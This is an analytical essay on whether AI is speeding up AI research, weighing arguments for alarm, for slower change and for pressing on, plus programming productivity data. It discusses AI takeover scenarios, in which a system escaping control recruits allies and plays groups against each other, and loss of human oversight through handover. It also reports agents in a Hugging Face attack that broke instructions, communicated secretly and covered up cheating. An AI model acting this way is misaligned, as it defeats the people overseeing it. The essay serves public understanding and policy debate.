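Remedies for one danger can worsen another. An AI system that obeyed its owner perfectly would remove the risk of losing control of it, but would also be well suited to helping an owner who wanted to take over. Keeping research inside one closely guarded project would make theft harder, but would give the people in charge more power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats AI takeover as one of a range of challenges partly for this reason. Another reason is that decades of technological change in a few years would strain institutions even if every AI system followed instructions.

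During a crisis, people might not be able to tell whether the danger came from an AI system or from a government. Christiano said in Toronto that an AI system trying to escape control could recruit human allies and set groups with conflicting aims against each other. Gibbs reports that if a government then tried to shut the system down, an ordinary person might reasonably suspect the government of abusing its powers.

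### Differences within the camp

Alarmed experts' probabilities are judgments, and they often refer to different events. Hinton has put the chance that AI escapes human control and wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. He used to warn that AI might surpass people within ten years. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports that in November he called Christiano's talk of 18 months "terrifying".

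Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year. He separately estimates the risk of an actual takeover, at about even odds if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes for better odds, but thinks the risk would remain very high even with realistic policies. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) notes that Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe, which gives his change of mind some weight. He had announced it by September, so unlike several other recent changes of mind, it does not depend on METR's November assessment.

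Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic about the outcome but more cautious about the date. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half, and thinks some people have overreacted to METR's findings. He wants plans that would work whether the critical events come in 2027 or later. But he writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that if recursive self-improvement does happen that quickly, it would be likely to kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect any superintelligence built with methods like today's to cause extinction by default, however quickly it arrives, so they think a slower pace helps only if people use the time to stop building it.

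These differences lead to different proposals. Chan and colleagues want governments to know what is happening inside the companies and to prepare ways to slow research, though they may never use them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for pacing, meaning slower gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Christiano wants the companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

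Late in November the camp also began to argue about whether people should ever hand power to AI systems. Opponents call the view that they should "Handoverism". Critics accuse Anthropic of planning such a handover, and Amodei has replied at length. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz says the company has no plan at all. He suggests that if nobody can build superintelligence without handing it power, perhaps nobody should build it.

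## The case that change will be slower

Most people who expect slower change accept that AI systems are improving quickly. Some doubt that the improvement will spread fast beyond the AI companies. Others doubt that it extends to the abilities that matter most, or that companies can keep paying for it. These doubts are independent of each other, and they weaken premises 2 and 3 of the case for alarm to different degrees.

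### How technology spreads

The most influential version of this case is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean something like electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

Their argument separates stages that each have their own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people start to use them. Organisations then rebuild themselves around the new technology, which takes longest. In the lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan illustrates this last stage with factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove the machinery through gears and belts. Owners at first replaced only the steam engine with an electric one and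 were disappointed. The gains came when they delivered power wherever a machine needed it and rearranged the floor around the assembly line, with new kinds of training, hiring and labour law. These changes took 40 years. Narayanan thinks the same stage has barely begun for AI, even in programming.

A more capable model does not remove these delays, because their causes lie outside the model. The pair's September 2025 guide to the essay, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the problems this causes. In law, competition can cancel out the gains, because if lawyers on both sides draft faster, both may file more.

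The guide also warns against mistaking access for use. Nearly a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but that includes doctors who use it to transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

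All this could be true even if research inside AI companies speeds up enormously. An AI company can use a new model the day it finishes training, because its staff are experts and it has no customers to persuade. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved between 2021 and 2026 from writing code by hand, to copying snippets from chatbots, to handing whole files to coding agents. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* treats faster model development and faster social change as separate questions, and expects barriers mainly to the second. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that impacts may be gradual at first and still end up unlike those of any earlier technology.

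When Anthropic published its figure for how much of its research AI does, Narayanan replied that automating tasks does not necessarily speed up progress. He argues that anything people understand well enough to specify becomes a task for AI, but that people remain the bottleneck because they still have to do the work between tasks, which is essential and hard to formalise. He adds that researchers who all use similar models may converge on similar ideas.

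But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and Narayanan thinks people could lose control of that process if it were fully automated. The argument that slow adoption will delay change is therefore strong for hospitals and law firms but much weaker for the few AI companies on which the case for alarm depends.

### What firms report

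The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) draws on this survey, in which the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months with the question unchanged. At that pace, half of US firms would be using AI by about 2031. The count gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank, and a firm that drafts the occasional email with a chatbot the same weight as one that has reorganised its work, so it is a poor measure of how extensively firms use AI.

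McKinsey's survey of larger businesses, *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), comes closer to measuring how deeply firms use AI. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this, since firms buy tools long before they learn to profit from them. But the result could also mean that the tools are not yet good enough, and the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

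### Success half the time

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thinks the tools are not good enough. METR caused a wave of alarm in May 2026 when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus pointed out that the chart requires models to succeed only half the time. A business that sends work straight to customers may need a 99% success rate, and METR publishes no line for that. He added that the tasks are all software, while a real engineer may oversee a project for months or years.

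Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 14 hours, but the curve METR fits to its results puts the model's 95% horizon at about three minutes and its 99% horizon at about eight seconds. The 95% and 99% figures are very rough, because task length is a poor guide to difficulty among short tasks. They still suggest that the model is dependable only on tasks far shorter than 14 hours.

AI models do worse on messy tasks. METR's original study of March 2025 also scored its tasks for messiness, meaning features of real work that tidy tests leave out. According to Transformer, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are now old, but OpenAI's 2026 figures for its own researchers' requests suggest the same.

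Marcus accepts that the 80% chart has the same general shape as the 50% one, which limits his argument. If the slope of the curve stays the same, every horizon doubles at the same rate. With a doubling every four months, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would grow from one hour to eight within a year. The 95% horizon would take about two and a half years to reach eight hours, and the 99% horizon about four. Requiring higher reliability would therefore delay the outcome by a few years, and would prevent it only if the doubling stopped. Marcus expects it to stop sooner or later, just as a baby that doubles its weight in its first months doesn't keep doing so. He is surely right that the trend must end, but the comparison doesn't show when.

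Research also tolerates failure better than customer service does. If a lab can easily check results, it can run an agent several times and keep the attempt that works. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks, and it disappears when results are hard to check.

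### What current methods may lack

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and long led AI research at Meta, makes the more basic objection that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He thinks a system needs a world model, an internal model of how things behave that lets it predict the results of its actions and plan ahead. In his view, text conveys too little about how the world works. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text.

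LeCun has also argued since 2023 that a system that writes one token at a time must go astray in long answers. If each token has a chance *e* of an error that ruins the answer, an answer of *n* tokens survives with probability

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a thousand-token answer is entirely correct 37% of the time, and a ten-thousand-token answer almost never is.

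The formula assumes that errors are never repaired, but agents do repair them when they get feedback such as a failed test or an error from a proof checker. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to about 17 million lines, which should have been hopeless by this formula. Marcus would credit the checker, since he attributes much of the recent progress to code interpreters and verification tools attached to the models. He may be right, but a company that wants faster research can use the combination either way. LeCun's objection still applies where no checker exists, and in robotics, where a system has to deal with the physical world. Most AI research happens in code and text, so a system could automate a good deal of it without learning to do physical tasks.

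*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) raises a related doubt: what is the "self" in self-improvement? It takes up a remark in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) that every improvement loop is a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". A test suite can replace a person's judgment on whether code runs, but some other signal has to replace the judgment on whether the code was worth writing. If people still choose the goals, build the graders and decide which results to keep, then "people improving software with software tools" describes the process better than "self-improvement" does. Salvaggio expects a loop without outside direction to behave like a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker, because copies of one model supply too little variety.

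His main evidence is an experiment in which AI agents were given research questions from unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote them judged the results. The agents managed the engineering but kept using approaches that had plainly failed. The experiment covered only two papers. Narayanan, whose team ran it, doesn't rely on the agents' persistence with failed approaches when he argues against an intelligence explosion, because developers might soon overcome that weakness.

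If AI tools let people improve models twice as fast, the next models arrive just as early whether or not anyone calls the process self-improvement. The distinction matters for what happens afterwards, because a process that needs people at every step can go only as fast as they do. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes roughly this position. It accepts that models will become central to building their successors, but predicts that friction will make progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

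### The price of more compute

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has modelled intelligence explosions, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum. His argument starts from poor returns to scale. In early scaling laws for language models, prediction error fell roughly as the twentieth root of training compute rose, so halving the error took about a million times as much compute.

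For a while, developers could improve models by scaling up reinforcement learning with little extra compute, because it began as a tiny share of the total. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. On this argument, some of the gains of 2024 to 2026 came from increases in reinforcement learning that companies can't repeat without using far more compute.

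Money also limits the pace of change. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending that year, up 77% from 2025. Three more years of growth at that rate would bring their annual spending to about $4 trillion, more than a tenth of US economic output. Investors would need to see very large revenues before funding this, and chip factories and power stations take years to build.

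Slower growth in compute would not halt progress, however. If growth in training compute fell from 3.5-fold a year to 1.5-fold while algorithmic efficiency kept tripling, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, doubling about a third less often. The slowdown would be greater if finding better algorithms depends on large experiments. Ord's argument is the best supported of the four, since nobody can increase spending at this rate for long. It applies less to 2027 and 2028, because the companies have already ordered much of the hardware they will use then.

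### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people, appear to support the slower view. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 survey. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

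The 2050 date for even odds of AGI is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the date to about 2057 and lowers the chance of AGI by 2039 to about one in five.

Other surveys give very different dates. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has separate questions for "weakly general" and general AI. In early 2022 the median forecast for each was later than 2040. Both medians fell steeply over the next year or so and have moved much less since. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

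| Forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a modest conversation test, does well on school mathematics and a language test, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a hard two-hour conversation test, exams and coding tests, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
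| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | An AI system on sale outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

The two AI Impacts questions describe nearly the same achievement, but their median answers in the same survey are 69 years apart. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164. A question's wording alone can apparently affect forecasts more than what forecasters know about AI.

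The panel's definition requires every occupation to meet the standard, so the slowest one determines the date. If 200 occupations each had an independent 99% chance of having met the standard by some year, the chance that all 200 had met it would be only 13%. Real occupations are not independent, so the effect is weaker, but it always pushes the date later. The price limit and the requirement that the system be on sale delay it further. At the other extreme, an essay in *Nature* claimed that AGI had already arrived. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

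The AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher has to master only one occupation, and a company could keep it for internal use. Such a system might exist in 2027 without contradicting the panel's median date of 2050 for AGI as it defines the term. The disagreement is over how soon other abilities would follow. People alarmed about AI expect an automated researcher to bring most of them within a few years. That is hard to reconcile with the panel's dates unless the automated researcher arrives late.

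Forecasters have repeatedly expected technical milestones to arrive later than they did. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, put a 60% chance on AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved a year later.

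The 2026 round shows the same pattern. The median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already estimated Mythos Preview's at 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, whereas doubling every four months would have reached it in the autumn of 2026.

Errors about benchmarks don't necessarily carry over to forecasts about society, though. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Kokotajlo has conceded that his 2021 forecast's predictions of social effects, unlike its technical ones, were mostly in the wrong direction.

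## The case for pressing on

Some people who accept that AI is speeding up AI research still oppose broad restraint, including a few who expect large consequences soon. They think the usual remedies would block benefits or put the wrong people in the lead.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball made a careful version of this case in "Iron Makes Iron", an essay he published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in November 2026, a week after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Ball is head of strategic futures at OpenAI and used to advise the White House on AI policy. He writes that the views are his own, but OpenAI would lose a good deal from a slowdown.

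Ball distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers write software with software. In strong recursion, a technology can "autonomously plan and execute the development of its successor". As far as Ball knows, this has never happened. Even people don't do it, since each generation inherits more knowledge but doesn't design better brains for its children.

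METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic has doubled concerns well-specified tasks. Ball suspects that human researchers usually specify these tasks, working toward objectives set by human managers. He therefore takes the study as good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR's own findings fit this view for now. The Indian Express reports that METR found human researchers still in control, but also saw signs that fully autonomous work "will play a larger role soon".

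Ball says weak recursion could make AI capabilities rise faster over the next year or so than ever before, and make the best systems more dangerous in fields such as chemistry. He would require the largest companies to admit embedded evaluators, disclose worrying incidents, keep strong security and undergo audits. He also wants laws worldwide to keep AI companies under practical human control. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. He thinks the climate movement went from fighting carbon emissions to treating energy use itself as a sickness, and he fears that AI policy will "pathologize the use of AI to improve AI" in the same way.

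His fear has some basis. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence might not affect ordinary research. But a waiting period before a company may use a newly trained model to develop later ones would directly restrict weak recursion, even if people stayed in charge throughout.

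### When help becomes control

Ball's distinction depends on who plans the work, and that can change gradually. A research team might first let an AI system write its code, then let it choose the experiments, judge the results and propose the next project. A person could approve every step and still lose practical control, because there is too much to check. Anthropic staff who use its most capable internal model told METR, in informal polls and interviews, that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. Suppose a researcher used to spend ten hours a week reviewing ten results. If she now gets 12 times as many results and still has ten hours, she can spend five minutes on each, enough to read a summary but not to check an experiment.

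Ball wants people to be in control in fact as well as in name, so he would presumably object to this. He has also described the pressure that leads to it. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which he adapted from a lecture at Harvard and again gives only his own views, describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems do nearly everything better than people. If people only slow the business down, managers have a powerful incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he urged his audience to reject the industry's belief that this outcome is inevitable.

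AI companies compete on research speed, so they face the same incentive. The more useful AI becomes as an assistant, the more a company gains by removing the people who slow it down. This is the best objection to treating weak recursion as safe in itself.

It isn't clear who would notice if a company handed important decisions over to AI. Anthropic told investors in November that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". But that threshold measures speed, so a company could cross it with people firmly in charge, or hand over important decisions without crossing it. The term "recursive self-improvement" doesn't help much either because, as METR (2026) points out, some people apply it to any feedback from AI to better AI, and others only to strong feedback.

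Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* says that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, wants governments to get reports on how much of the research loop the companies have automated. Such reports would address the question more directly than a measure of speed. An embedded evaluator could also record how often people change or reject what the AI proposes. A low rate might mean good proposals or careless review, but the evaluator could tell which by planting bad proposals and counting how many get through. All this requires access, and even METR described its flow of information as relatively narrow and said that Anthropic had denied a few of its requests.

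Some of the people building these systems doubt that monitoring would be enough. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, wants people to keep control with the help of AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Mowshowitz reports that Barak thinks people would quickly lose control on the present path. Preventing this would take a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" observes that organisations tend to give more and more of themselves over to AI, whatever their original goal. Ball's distinction describes the research of October 2026 fairly well, but it is little help in predicting when that will change.

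### Lost benefits

Ball expects AI to revolutionize biomedicine soon, and argues that most dangerous abilities also have beneficial uses. A system that is better at designing chemicals, for instance, could produce new materials as well as poisons.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) makes the bolder claim that never developing superintelligence would be worse than running even a moderate risk of extinction. The essay reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to "if no one builds it, everyone dies". It argues that a pause might mean never developing superintelligence, because recent progress depends on a rush of investment that might not return if interrupted. Progress would then depend on the slow, steady improvement of chips.

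This worry is reasonable for an open-ended ban but much less convincing for a pause of a few months. The data centres would still be there, companies could keep selling the models they already have, and hospitals and laboratories could keep using them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations take decades to absorb a new technology, existing systems will bring further benefits for years. A short pause would mainly delay what only better models could do, and new drugs would need years of clinical trials in any case.

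### Learning safety through use

Ball also argues that restraint could make AI less safe. Every frontier company uses AI to monitor its agents, protect its computers and study how its models work. Without that help, he thinks, making AI safe would be much harder and perhaps impossible. In his Harvard lecture he pointed to a wave of security disclosures in October 2026, after frontier AI systems found critical flaws in core internet infrastructure. He thinks hostile governments may already have known about some of these flaws.

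Finding a flaw is only the first step, however. In November, Mowshowitz's *AI #195* described a rise in computer failures, some of which the affected organisations blamed on hurried patching. Better models are also not automatically better at safety work. *AI #194* notes that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

Companies can learn a lot from failures they survive and can study, as OpenAI did from the attack on Hugging Face, but they could not learn this way from a takeover that succeeded the first time. Learning through use is therefore a good reason to try systems widely while their failures are still small, but a poor reason to move quickly to systems whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

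### China and the question of who leads

In September 2026, Amodei asked the leading AI companies to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while US President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Axios reported that Trump said the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that month CBS News quoted him saying the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", though he also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits with six technology executives.

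Nvidia sells chips to the AI companies, so a slowdown would reduce its sales. Mowshowitz says Huang has since resigned and describes him as very keen to sell advanced chips to China. People who oppose a slowdown because they fear China are unlikely to welcome those sales, so the opponents of a slowdown do not share one strategy.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. That shows one company can hold back a product on its own judgment, but its restraint doesn't help if a competitor judges differently. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, sounded more worried in November. Common Dreams quoted him as saying that a good outcome probably requires the whole industry to depart from its "default path".

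The argument from competition is that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will catch up, and then nobody careful will be in the lead. Even some people alarmed about AI see value in a lead. When AI advances threatened widely used encryption in early December, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that such surprises could be terrifying if American companies with closed models didn't have a large lead.

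Estimates of the American lead vary. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable, though Mowshowitz, in *AI #177 Part 2*, suspected that the score overstated its abilities. By late September, on a revised version of the index, SiliconANGLE put Kimi K3 at 44, while Artificial Analysis had the leading model at 58. Either lead would probably disappear during a long American pause if China kept going. China is less certain to do so than people who make this argument usually assume. Mowshowitz reads a July speech by Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, as favouring openness and opposing loss of control, though the speech does not commit China to stopping.

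### Scott Alexander's objection to stopping alone

Ball compares his worries with a recent critique of the safety movement, apparently "Against SURA", by Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is the view that safety-minded companies should stop, their worried employees should resign, and safety-minded countries should restrict AI, whatever their rivals do.

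*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alexander's argument before criticising it. Alexander prefers working for a global pause but thinks this will probably fail. If it does, he argues, a good outcome may depend on the leading companies taking alignment seriously, and SURA would take the companies that do out of the race. Mowshowitz agrees that people should prepare for efforts to secure a pause to fail, but he thinks moderate versions of SURA might help even then. He also thinks that people who believe they are building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue.

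Alexander therefore only partly sides with the people who want to press on. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes his clarification that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026). As he describes it, the safety-minded companies race ahead, stop together when AI is about to become really dangerous, and then work on safety until just before their rivals catch up. He thinks this amounts to an openly domineering plan for American supremacy, because both assume that "we are the good guys". A Chinese company could reason the same way, and then everyone would accelerate. The plan also limits the time for safety work to the length of the lead, so a six-month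 lead allows at most six months.

A company could also pause on the condition that others follow. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one company halt its frontier training, move staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its competitors don't join. In that case, the company would lose roughly as much time as the pause lasted. This answers much of Alexander's objection. Irving admits that such a promise may not be easier to obtain than a plain pause, since the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing.

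### Rules that favour the largest companies

Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI "less transparent and more consolidated". Rules can consolidate the industry because compliance has fixed costs. If a rule costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20%. Rules can also put the greatest burden on open models, which anyone can download and run. The Hindustan Times reported that in August Zuckerberg urged the US government to lower barriers to such models.

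How much regulation shields large AI companies from competition depends on the rule. Ball's requirements would mostly avoid this problem because they would apply only to the largest companies. A cap on frontier capabilities would even help smaller companies catch up, but a licence that only three companies could obtain would protect those three from new competitors.

A more cynical version holds that the companies exaggerate the danger to get such rules. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. It also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the concern, but it doesn't show that any particular rule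 is fair to their competitors. Opponents of regulation have interests too. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting much of the online campaign against AI safety.

### Disputed facts and different weights

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Ball sees almost no sign of strong recursion, while the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who claim no expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition. But it accepts that they broke instructions, communicated in secret and covered up cheating. Agents that do this may be hard to stop whether or not they act of their own volition.

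The founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the safety community had no standard argument for them to answer and "no single text" that unified it (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). That complaint has lost some force since Christiano and Chan and colleagues set out their reasoning step by step in 2026.

People who agreed on all the facts could still weigh them differently. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of the world's population. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A thirty-year delay would have to lower it by more than 20 points. Anyone who also counts future generations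 should accept much longer delays, because extinction would prevent all of those lives. Someone who cares mainly about relatives who are ill now, or about their own country's power, may accept only much shorter ones.

The result of this calculation depends heavily on the size of the risk. If the risk is close to 50%, as Christiano fears, a year of useful safety work could easily lower it by one percentage point. If the total risk is only 0.5%, no one-year delay could lower it enough to pass the test for people alive today.

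## What AI has done to programmers' output

Premise 1 of the case for alarm is that AI already speeds up AI research, and much of the evidence for it comes from programming. The published figures differ widely but are mostly compatible, because they measure different things and different generations of tools. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to, a study of more than 100,000 programmers found 30% more finished software, and a 2025 experiment found that AI made programmers slower.

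### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

Claims about AI and programming may be about the share of code that AI writes, the amount of code that programmers merge (add to the shared version of a program), the time they save on a task, the number of products they finish, or the value of those products. AI can write a very large share of the code while the value of the products barely changes.

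Suppose a programmer finishes one feature in a 40-hour week. She spends 10 hours writing its 500 lines of code and 30 hours working out what users need, testing the feature and releasing it. When she starts using an AI agent, the same feature takes 1,000 lines because the agent's code is wordier. The agent writes 800 of them. She writes the other 200 in four hours, and spends one hour instructing the agent and two extra hours checking its work. The feature now takes her 37 hours instead of 40, so she finishes 8% more features. If the extra features are ones she used to consider half as worthwhile as the rest, the value of her work rises by 4%.

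| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 0% | 80% |
| Lines merged per week | 500 | about 1,080 |
| Hours to write one feature's code | 10 | 5 |
| Features finished per week | 1 | 1.08 |
| Value of a week's work | 100 | 104 |

The gain is small because writing code took only a quarter of her week. Even an agent that wrote all her code instantly and without mistakes would let her finish only a third more features. This limit is called Amdahl's law. If a task takes a fraction *p* of the total time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. This overall speedup can never exceed 1 / (1 − *p*).

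Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar guess about AI companies. It expected engineers' productivity to less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort. Such code can be well written and still do something that hardly matters, so the guess does not require a large fall in code quality, although one reader objected that it did.

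### What the companies' figures count

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its system for tracing code to Claude has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Its leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. In January 2026, Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny put the share at "pretty much 100%" across the company, according to Fortune (2026). He was describing how his colleagues work, so the May count is the better measurement.

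Google's figure is 75%. Shares from different companies are comparable only if the companies count in the same way. A company that includes accepted autocomplete suggestions, for example, will report a higher share than one that counts only agents' work.

Anthropic also says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it adds that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Elsewhere, the same document uses 2021 to 2025 as the baseline. The 2024 baseline makes more sense, because output per engineer was flat until 2024 and already rising in 2025.

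Anthropic's most dramatic figure comes from a test it repeats for every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and tries to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These figures measure how fast the code runs rather than how fast a programmer works, and they depend heavily on how slow the starting code was. Anthropic warns against reading them as a speed-up of real training runs. They are still good evidence that Claude beats skilled people at engineering tasks with a fixed goal and a result that a computer can time.

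Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic would presumably not have spent four years of an engineer's time on those errors, so the time saved overstates how much the fixes were worth to the company.

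### From eight times the code to more research

In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies for research. He defines researcher uplift as the factor *U* for which AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything *U* times as fast. The eightfold figure is the number of lines merged per contributor in the second quarter of 2026, divided by the same number for 2021 to 2024. It is an average, so a few very heavy users of AI could account for much of the rise.

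Kwa starts with the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard way for economists to describe output that needs two inputs:

*Y* = *C*^β × *N*^(1−β).

Here *Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work (such as thinking and writing), and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work, so *N* stays the same. If the amount of code rises by a factor of *M*, research output rises by a factor of *M*^β. With *M* = 8 and β = ½, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

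This function builds in an assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. A more general function, called CES for "constant elasticity of substitution", lets that vary:

*Y* = [β*C*^ρ + (1−β)*N*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

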